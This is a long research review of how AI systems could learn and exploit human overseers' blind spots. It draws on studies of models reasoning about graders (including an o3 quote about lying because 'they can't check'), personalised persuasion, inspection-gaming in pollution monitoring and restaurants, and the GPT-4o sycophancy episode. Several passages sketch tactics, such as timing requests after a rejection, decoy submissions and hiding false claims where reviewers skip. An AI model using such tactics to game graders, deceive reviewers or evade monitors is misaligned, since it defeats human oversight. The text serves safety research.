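These results suggest a way for a model to exploit people it has never dealt with. Researchers have published many findings about what human raters overlook. A model could learn those findings during its initial training and use them later if some part of its training rewarded doing so. The experiment does not show how often this happens, because the researchers invented the errors and taught the model to exploit them.

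### Beliefs that arise in ordinary training

Models also form beliefs about graders without being given them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) tracked the reasoning o3 wrote before answering over a single training run. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no tasks of that kind. Broader reasoning about scoring or oversight also became more common in capability tests.

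Some of this reasoning was about whether anyone would check. In one test, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety review board. It reasoned, "they can't check. So we can lie", then considered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers.

A model's reasoning about its grader is not always accurate. The model may correctly recognise a test but be wrong about what the test rewards, in which case it would gain nothing from its beliefs about the grader.

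Later training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, the share of samples with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test about falsifying logs. It hardly changed in a test with an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%), and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test that gave the model a motive to hide its abilities. In the log test, the model may have reasoned about graders less often, or it may only have put that reasoning in writing less often.

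A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues gave two o3 checkpoints tasks designed to elicit actions based on such beliefs. The models mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without the model mentioning graders.

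Anthropic looked for these unspoken beliefs in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on how it tested the model. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and compared the results with a second method because the descriptions can include made-up details. In some coding environments, a version of Mythos 5 often registered that its work would be graded, almost always without writing this down. Usually it only passively expected grading, but sometimes it seemed to be tailoring its work to the grader. Both patterns became more common during training, mainly in environments where the model had more opportunity to exploit an AI grader.

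To test whether the expectation affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it inside the model. The model then made fewer remarks that presented minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or said it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell. This is a more natural test than those with planted beliefs, because the expectation arose in training. The researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. The effects were mostly on how the model presented its work, but an overseer who skims the report and skips the code sees little else.

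The model also showed less awareness of graders in real use inside the company than in training. When the researchers made training tasks look more like real use, the presentation habits became less common, but awareness of the grader fell only modestly. Something about the training tasks must therefore have encouraged those habits in addition to the model's awareness of the grader.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, counted only mentions of a grader in what the model wrote. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model mentioned a grader in most of its longer coding tasks, even though the prompts did not, and the rate changed little after that. In training environments meant to teach good conduct, the rate was about 5% by the end. Most of these mentions involved no attempt to exploit the grader. In some separate tests, Mythos 5.1 evaded monitors better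 than any other model Anthropic tried.

### From an automated grader to one person

Almost all the graders in these studies were programs or AI models. Such a grader may apply the same rule millions of times during training, so even a small advantage from knowing the rule adds up. A human overseer gives a system far fewer responses, and her habits may change. In the o3 experiments, the closest thing to human overseers was "users", described as programmers around the world. When the grader's preferences conflicted with the users', later checkpoints favored the grader's more strongly. Training against an automated grader therefore does not seem to make a model more eager to please people in general. Training on ratings from people or simulated users might.

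The planted beliefs were also much easier to learn than a person's habits would be. The models read thousands of documents that stated the grader's preference outright. A system would have to infer from a particular reviewer's comments and approvals that she never reads test files, and then remember this or find it in the record of the session.

Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test that step. They could give two copies of a system long records of work with the same reviewer, with equal numbers of checks and rejections. The reviewer would read the code but not the tests in one record, and the reverse in the other. Neither record would describe this habit. If each copy then did worse work on the part the reviewer had skipped in its record, it must have inferred the habit and acted on it. The records would have to look like ordinary work, because a system that worked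 out their purpose might behave well in both cases.

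## Experiments comparing general and individual models of people

A system that works with one overseer for months can learn things about her that it could not learn from people in general. How much this knowledge helps depends on how much overseers differ. In the inspection example, the system earns 1 for each bad submission the overseer misses and loses 2 for each one she catches. Suppose every overseer reads either the code or the tests, but not both. If 90% skip the tests, a system that knows only this figure can put all its bad work in the tests and earn 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per submission. A system that knows which part each overseer skips earns 1, so individual knowledge adds 0.3. If overseers are evenly divided, bad work in either place loses 0.5 per submission on average, so general knowledge is useless and individual knowledge adds the full 1.

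In most experiments that compare the two, individual knowledge adds something, but less than general knowledge does.

### Individual habits in rock-paper-scissors

People's habits differ. Sundvall and Dyson's players had opposite biases, and the best memory length for Wang and colleagues' predictor varied from player to player. But a system can exploit a personal habit for months only if the habit lasts that long.

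In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025), Arai, Jacob and colleagues had online volunteers play 300 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against a program that updated its predictions after every round. They analysed the 298 players who finished and seemed to be paying attention. On average, these players had 15.4 more losses than wins, or about 5 per 100 rounds. The standard deviation across players was 28.1, whereas luck alone would give about 14, so some players were probably much easier for the program to beat than others.

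The researchers also searched each game for 54 simple rules, such as repeating a move after a win. Players seemed to follow a rule for a while and then drop it, and different players used different sets of rules. Players did better just after an apparent switch, when the program's predictions were out of date. The method for detecting switches gave many false alarms in simulations. If the pattern is real, however, a model of an individual needs constant updating.

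Only 15 of the players played a second game, on average about ten minutes after the first. Measures of their play in the two games were only weakly correlated, which is little evidence for habits that last for months. The link with personality was also weak. Arai and colleagues used 1,521 measures of play to predict how 193 players had scored on a questionnaire about traits associated with autism. For social skills, imagination and liking for routine, the predictions were only slightly better than assuming that everyone had the average score. Data on an overseer's personality would probably do little to help predict her habits of play.

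### Predicting one person's ratings

Knowing the individual helps more when people are judging by taste. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, asked 30 people in their twenties to rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. They tuned an image-recognition network, already trained on average ratings, on 255 of a person's ratings and tested it on the other 45. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.561 points. A fuller system that also interviewed the person and used language models to score each photograph for features that might matter to them had an average error of 0.549.

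Each participant then tried the same task for five others, using each person's 255 ratings and an interview summary to predict their remaining ratings. Both AI systems beat the best of the five human predictors for 22 of the 30 targets. The average rating from the other 29 participants, which uses no knowledge of the target, beat the best human predictor for only 8. The human predictors' mistakes tended to lean toward their own tastes.

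The AI systems' predictions were also closer to a person's original ratings than the ratings she gave the same photographs at least two weeks later. This could happen even if the systems captured her taste only partly, because her own ratings may vary at random. If each rating combines a settled taste with a random error, a perfect model of her taste would differ from her first rating only by the error in that rating, but her second rating has an error of its own. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, her second rating will differ from her first by √2 times as much on average, or about 41% more than the perfect model would.

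The fuller system's error was 0.552 without the interview data, almost the same as with it. Nearly all the useful information about the person was therefore already in her ratings, which an overseer supplies as part of her work. Abe and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the interview was crucial, because the fuller system was significantly better than the tuned network only when it had the interview data.

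Preferences between written answers seem harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models predict individual users' preferences, and the best model stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores for personalised answers and human ratings. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which also limits how well any single model can predict them.

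### Training on one person's ratings

A developer could also train a model directly on an individual's ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated language models' answers two years earlier. They tuned one copy of a small Meta model on everyone's ratings together. They tuned another copy on the same ratings, but it also learned a short code for each person, which it received before that person's prompt. Each person then talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which.

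| Model | Share of people's first choices | Rating compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Original model with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings, with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |

About three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from knowing what people like in general. The individual code added 1.46 points. When people's first choice was one of the two tuned models, they picked the individual version about 53% of the time. The original dataset held only about 46 ratings per person, and more or newer ratings might have widened the gap. The age of the ratings was probably not the main problem, though, since 92% of people said the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

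Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after controlling for length and other traits. If that link is causal, the added sycophancy raised ratings by about 1.1 points, almost as much as everything the model learned about the individual. A system can therefore gain nearly as much from exploiting a weakness most raters share as from having a detailed record of one rater.

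Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o role-play each participant using their survey answers. Its rankings closely matched the four models' overall popularity. But when it read a participant's own four conversations, it picked their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participant's own ratings identified their favourite 69% of the time.

### Personalised persuasion

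Early experiments on personalised persuasion gave conflicting results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, defended an experiment in which tailoring political messages to people's demographics had made no difference, though they thought other methods or better models might show an effect.

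The best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people in the United States debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, on a side chosen at random. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than those who debated a person without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the information than without it.

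Measuring how much the personal information helped GPT-4 requires comparing its two versions with each other. The article originally reported a significant difference between them, but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a 48.7% increase in the odds (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). Each version took part in only 150 debates, and the estimate is so uncertain that an increase would have had to be about 53% to be significant. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personal information or with none.

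Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger test, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They tried three ways of personalising:

- adding the person's initial opinion and her reasons for it to the model's instructions
- training the model on conversations that included such information, along with demographic and political details
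- using a reward model with the same information to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies

Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. A typical conversation moved people 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about 5% of the effect. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points. For open models, choosing replies with a reward model trained on other people's conversations added 2.32 points.

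After the correction, these results no longer conflict, because the interval from the debates includes effects as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Chance in the smaller experiment is the simplest explanation for the difference between the estimates. If there is a real difference, the amount of information cannot explain it, since Hackenburg and colleagues' models had more. Instructions might matter, because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to use the personal details "astutely" to persuade its opponent. But the personalised reward model selected replies for their persuasive effect, and it gained little too. The format may also have contributed, because Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a model that started with no information could learn about the person from her replies.

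Personalisation can add little if the same arguments work on most people, just as it adds little when nearly all overseers skip the tests. Facts and evidence have persuaded people across hundreds of issues, which suggests that the same arguments often do work on most people.

### Memory and repeated contact

A system might learn more about a person from longer contact than from a short profile. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about their relationships every day for five days. One version of the model had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long survey, and a third had neither. People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the model. They felt closer to all three versions as the days passed, and found them more useful and competent.

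After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the non-personalised one. The version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise must have made people less willing. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and the group with survey profiles partly caught up.

The final task was more like oversight. People judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of them impossible, and believed that their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. Those who had talked with the personalised versions accepted only 0.12 to 0.17 more impossible suggestions on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with memory accepted about half a plausible suggestion more, but this result came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the many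 comparisons. The experiment gives no sign that five days of memory made people worse at rejecting bad suggestions, although the models had not been trained to get suggestions accepted.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used an AI assistant for much longer. Their 3,160 participants first used the assistant for four weeks, and many gave it a summary of their preferences from an assistant they already used. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open argument with a separate chatbot.

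The experiment did not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the familiar assistant also had far fewer chances to argue. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and never did so with 40% of the people it was meant to persuade. But rarity was not the only reason for the small effect, since three months with the same assistant did not make people easy to influence in passing. Even among those who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068, and people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded.

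### From persuasion to approval

An AI agent has many more chances to influence its overseer than that assistant had, because she has to decide on each request. Its influence also only needs to last until she records her decision. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The immediate effect matters more for a system seeking approval.

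However, approval is an action, and what changes people's opinions may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI models and types of conversation. The combinations that changed opinions most were not the ones that most influenced actions such as signing a petition. In a second experiment, focusing on information was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for changing behaviour. The gains that Hackenburg and colleagues measured may therefore be a poor guide to which methods would win approvals.

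An overseer can also test what a system tells her, whereas a political opinion usually can't be checked this way. In the most persuasive of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Checking takes time, so an overseer who received a report like that would have to choose which claims to check, and a system that knew her habits could put the false ones where she was unlikely to check.

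The models in these persuasion experiments were given people's ages, opinions or past conversations, but no record of the mistakes those people had failed to notice. Such a record could be more useful than a profile if overseers differ more in what they miss than in how they respond to arguments. Williams and colleagues' model benefited from telling users apart because the two groups rewarded opposite behaviour. Similarly, if one reviewer skips the tests and another skips the documentation, a system has to identify the reviewer to predict which mistakes will go unnoticed.

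## Observations of inspectors, judges and people who oversee AI

Judges, inspectors and reviewers make decisions that matter, often for years, and their records show whether the habits found in laboratory games persist at work. In a few cases, the records also show whether the people being overseen exploited those habits.

### Decisions that reverse after a run

People asked to make up a sequence of coin tosses switch between heads and tails too often. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found a similar habit in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups, approving one case made people less likely to approve the next, even when its merits were the same.

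American immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and the judges hear them in the order of filing, so one decision should barely predict the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue's 2015 slides on the same study cover about 150,000 decisions by 357 judges, who granted asylum 30% of the time on average. Across all decisions, a grant lowered the chance that the judge would grant the next case by only half a percentage point. The drop was 3.3 points when the researchers left out judges who nearly always decide the same way and compared only similar types of case heard on the same day. Two grants in a row lowered the chance of a third by 5.5 points compared with two denials. The researchers estimate that up to 2% of decisions would have gone the other way if the previous ones had been different.

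Umpires provide a cleaner test, because cameras record where each pitch went. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The effect was much larger when the call was uncertain, at 3.5 points for pitches within an inch and a half of the edge of the zone, compared with 0.2 points for obvious ones.

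The largest effect came from an experiment in which Indian loan officers reviewed old applications, six at a time. Some officers earned the same amount for approving a bad loan as a good one. In this group, those who did not lean strongly toward approving or rejecting were about 23 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. When pay depended on getting the answer right, the drop was about 5 points.

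This experiment's design could have produced some alternation by itself. Each set of six loans contained four good ones and two bad ones, so the chance that the next loan was good was three in five after a good loan and four in five after a bad one. An officer who judged every loan correctly would therefore have seemed to avoid runs. But the 23-point drop remained after the researchers controlled for the quality of the loan under review, so the mix of loans cannot explain much of it.

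### What the pattern would be worth

An applicant who knew about this habit would want to come right after a rejection. If a decision-maker approves a share *a* of cases, and an approval lowers the next applicant's chance of approval by *d*, then an applicant who always follows a rejection has a chance of approval *a* × *d* higher than one at a random place in the queue.

| Decision | Drop after an approval | Gain from always following a rejection |
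|---|---|---|
| Asylum, similar cases on the same day | 3.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Strike calls, all pitches | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Strike calls, edge of the zone | 3.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Loans, moderate officers without pay for accuracy | 23 points | 11 to 17 points |

The last row assumes that these officers approve between half and three-quarters of applications. For judges and umpires, someone who knew the pattern would gain at most about one extra approval per hundred cases. Knowing the pattern would not help anyone bet on asylum decisions, because the best guess is a denial whatever the judge decided last.

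Asylum applicants also cannot choose their place in the queue, so the habit harms those who happen to follow a grant, but nobody is exploiting it. Pitchers can choose where to throw, and after a called strike their next pitch was 1.7 percentage points more likely to be in the strike zone. That would make sense if they expected the umpire to be stricter about calling another strike, but it is weak evidence that they know about the habit because they have many other reasons to change their aim.

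An AI agent could hold back a doubtful request until its overseer had just rejected something. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, so this opportunity would arise only about once in 33 requests. It would arise much more often with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. The agent could also create the opportunity by first submitting a decoy that the overseer would probably reject.

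Experience seems to weaken the habit. In Chen and colleagues' figures, the drop after a grant was 4.8 points for less experienced judges and 1.6 points for experienced ones. Loan officers who spent longer on an application were also less influenced by the previous one. Overseers are therefore most likely to show the habit when they decide borderline items quickly and have little reason to be accurate.

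### Published schedules

Air pollution monitoring is a better test of exploitation, because those being monitored could look up the schedule. From 2001 to 2013, many American monitors measured particles in the air only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published before each year began. Counties with too much pollution on those dates faced costly restrictions. The agency had chosen a fixed schedule partly because a random one would have been more expensive to run.

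Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on the one day in six when monitors ran with pollution on the other five. Around 1,193 monitoring sites, particle levels averaged 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Several comparisons point to the schedule as the cause. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared.

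The gap was larger than average in places with more at stake. It was over 7% when the previous month's readings had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Zou thinks local governments helped to coordinate the response, because individual factories would rarely know the latest readings. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy.

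Pollution seems to have fallen on monitored days without rising on the others, but the schedule still made a small effort look much larger. A county that cuts pollution by 7% on one day in six lowers its recorded average by 7% but its true average by only about 1.2%. If the EPA had chosen the same number of days at random and kept them secret, the county would have had to cut pollution every day to improve its record as much.

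The schedule was public for the whole period, yet most places made little use of it. The potential gain was large, but changing a whole area's emissions for one day is difficult, and many areas were in no danger of breaking the limit. Areas with many wood-product makers, which often run below full capacity, were more likely to have large gaps. An AI system that controls its own work would not need to coordinate with anyone, so the 1.6% average is a poor guide to what it would do with a known schedule.

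Later figures are larger but harder to interpret. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that fine-particle pollution was 9% higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. Zou had found no significant gap at such sites. The inspectors also found a 4% gap at sites that were supposed to run every day, which cannot be due to the published calendar.

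One possible explanation is that local agencies, which run the monitors, sometimes turn them off when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found groups of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. In these cases the agencies did not need to predict their overseer, because they controlled the measuring equipment. An AI agent that writes its own tests or keeps its own logs has a similar advantage.

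The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended giving the schedule only to state, local and tribal agencies and the laboratories that work with them, and the EPA agreed. This should make it harder for a factory to time its emissions. But the local governments that Zou suspects of coordinating the response would still have the schedule. Keeping a checking pattern secret helps only if it is hidden from those with a reason to exploit it.

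### Random patrols and surprise inspections

Some security forces use computers to randomize their schedules. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. The program assumes that an attacker will study the patrols before choosing a target. It gives more important targets a higher chance of protection, then draws the schedule at random. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used programs built on the same idea. Attacks are so rare that no one can tell how many these schedules have prevented, so restaurant inspections offer better evidence of how much surprise helps.

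Health inspectors in Las Vegas do not announce their visits, but casinos, hotels and shopping malls often contain several restaurants. Once an inspector starts on one, the others can guess that they may be next. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) compared each of 1,312 restaurants' results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later. Inspectors gave restaurants 21% more penalty points when the restaurants were inspected first, and recorded 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness or injury.

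The difference was concentrated in problems that staff can fix quickly, which supports the idea that restaurants used the warning to clean up. It was about 1.2 points per inspection. A critical violation counts for 5 points, so a restaurant with a warning avoided the equivalent of about one critical violation every four inspections. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), an earlier study, found that surprise inspections in Los Angeles County detected 7.75% more violations. The records gave only the date of each inspection, so the study could not separate the first restaurant of a visit from those with a warning, and it probably understated the effect.

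These inspections were predictable only for an hour or so, and only because one check gave away the next. An overseer who reviews several files in one sitting gives a similar warning if the AI system can see her first comment and still change the other files. She could avoid this by freezing all the files before she opens the first. Makofske similarly suggests sending a team to inspect several restaurants at once.

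### Learning what one inspector cares about

Restaurants also seem to learn the preferences of individual inspectors. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) studied 426,831 inspections of Florida restaurants. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than inspectors who had been there before. The number fell sharply on the new inspector's second visit, then rose again when another inspector took over.

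Jin and Lee attribute this cycle partly to differences in what inspectors look for, since a restaurant that expects the same inspector back has most reason to fix what that person noticed last time. The other cause they give is that inspectors look less carefully once they know a place. After allowing for inspectors' different standards, they found that a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think this difference is mostly due to attention.

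Only the first of these counts as leverage, since the second is a drop in effort. If attention explains 13 to 18 points of the 27-point gap, tailoring to the inspector could explain the remaining 9 to 14. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different comparisons. Bribery is an unlikely explanation, since fines followed only 1.6% of regular inspections and a separate office set the amounts.

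This is the field evidence closest to the case of an AI system that models one reviewer. Most restaurants could model their inspector without statistics, using only a list of what the inspector had written down last time. A coding agent with access to a reviewer's old comments has the same kind of information. If the reviewer always asks for clearer variable names and never mentions error handling, the agent could learn to improve the names and neglect the rest, even without intending to deceive her.

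Training all inspectors to look for the same things would make it harder to cater to each one individually, but it would not stop their attention from falling after the first visit. Changing inspectors more often helps with both problems. With an AI system, changing reviewers helps less if the new reviewer overlooks the same things as the old one, which is likely when the system has learned what reviewers in general miss.

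### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, which makes their responses easy to predict. Whether a system gains anything from this predictability depends on how many of the harmful requests are among the 3% that users reject.

Experience changes both how often people approve these agents' actions and how they supervise them. In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to give fewer routine approvals and instead supervise the agent as it works. To exploit them, a system would then have to predict when they are watching and what makes them step in.

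These figures do not show that experience caused the change. People who trust the agent may be more likely to keep using it, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Any comparison between new and experienced overseers has the same problem unless it follows the same people over time, as Yu and colleagues did with code reviewers.

### Planting errors for people to find

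An experiment with planted errors can measure how much bad work people accept, which approval rates cannot show. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables, but only the last seven, which contained four errors, counted toward the results.

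Sceptics of AI and automation caught more of the errors than people with a more favourable attitude, but also rejected more correct figures. On balance the sceptics were more accurate. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for these and for time spent. The result covers only the 1,230 people who had answered the survey about attitudes, fewer than half of the participants. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may have made them better at the task.

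A system would have to know a person's attitude to use this finding, but it could exploit differences between types of error without knowing anything about the individual. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes and about 77% each of figures from the wrong year and figures from the wrong category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. They would miss about 33% of errors if all four kinds were equally common, but 69% if a system made only the last kind.

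That 36-point increase is about twice the leverage that Wen and colleagues' programming model gained over the students who checked its code. The comparison favors the system because it assumes that a system could turn any error into a question of rules, whereas Wen and colleagues measured what a trained model actually did. Some of the tables were also too hard for online workers, and an expert in emissions reporting would probably have caught more errors.

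The first three suggestions were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, but this made no clear difference to how they judged the next seven. A system could not have gained much here by building trust with three good answers, although three may be too few to build it. When people had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, they missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A system that made rejection more work than approval could therefore get more bad work accepted.

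A bonus of only £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect, whereas pay for accuracy greatly reduced the habit of reversing in the loan experiment. The bonus was small, and most workers could expect not to win it. It would also do little to prevent errors that people lacked the knowledge to recognise.

### Errors that look like approval

Overseers may also find it easier to catch an AI that is too strict than one that is too lenient. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, gave 11 teaching assistants a tool that judged whether economics essays met each point in a marking guide. The assistants could change any judgment before the student saw it. They kept 88.7% of the judgments.

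The AI tended to be too strict. Four of the assistants said in interviews that they preferred this, because checking a wrongly flagged problem is easier than finding a missed one. One said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." Lu and colleagues did not test this belief by measuring how often the assistants caught each kind of mistake.

In a separate check, an expert marked 60 of the essays and disagreed with 15.4% of the AI's judgments, while the assistants changed only 11.3% of judgments in the essays they marked with its help. If the expert was right and the two sets of essays were similar, the assistants left at least a quarter of the AI's mistakes uncorrected, and more if some of their changes were wrong. Marking is partly a matter of opinion, however, so some of these "mistakes" may be ordinary disagreements.

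The trial also shows that a rising approval rate can be misleading. On first drafts of the first assignment, the assistants changed an average of 4.74 of the AI's judgments per essay, but on the second they changed only 0.67. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer marking guides, which they say had made the AI more accurate. This is a better explanation than that the assistants had stopped checking, because the researchers had swapped the groups between assignments, so the assistants who used the AI for the second one were using its judgments for the first time.

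They also suggest using the assistants' corrections to train the AI. If the four assistants are right about what they notice, this could make the AI too lenient. The assistants would correct most of its unfair criticisms but few of its unearned passes, so it could reduce corrections by passing more work. The developers could prevent this by having a second person mark a random sample of essays without seeing the AI's judgments.

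Raters' mental state may also create patterns in training data. People who spend hours reading distressing material might start to prefer different answers, and if many raters changed in the same way, averaging their ratings would not remove the change. Nobody has yet shown that such a shift occurs in ratings used for training, or that a model has learned from it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published an account of a GPT-4o update it had withdrawn a few days earlier. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made more use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

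The release reached all users by 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was very unlikely to catch this problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new training had rewarded the model for being liked. The expert testers were useful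 because they were judging something other than whether they liked it.

The episode is strong evidence that ordinary user feedback can help push a model to please people at their expense, and that a developer's checks can miss this. It is weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings alone, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The model also did not need to predict how any particular person would respond. OpenAI found that memory of past conversations could worsen the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did.

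In its account, OpenAI does not say how many users accepted bad advice they would otherwise have rejected, so the account has no figure to compare with those from Wen and colleagues' experiments. The company said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release, and promised to hold back a model if testers had serious doubts about its behaviour, even when users in trials preferred it.
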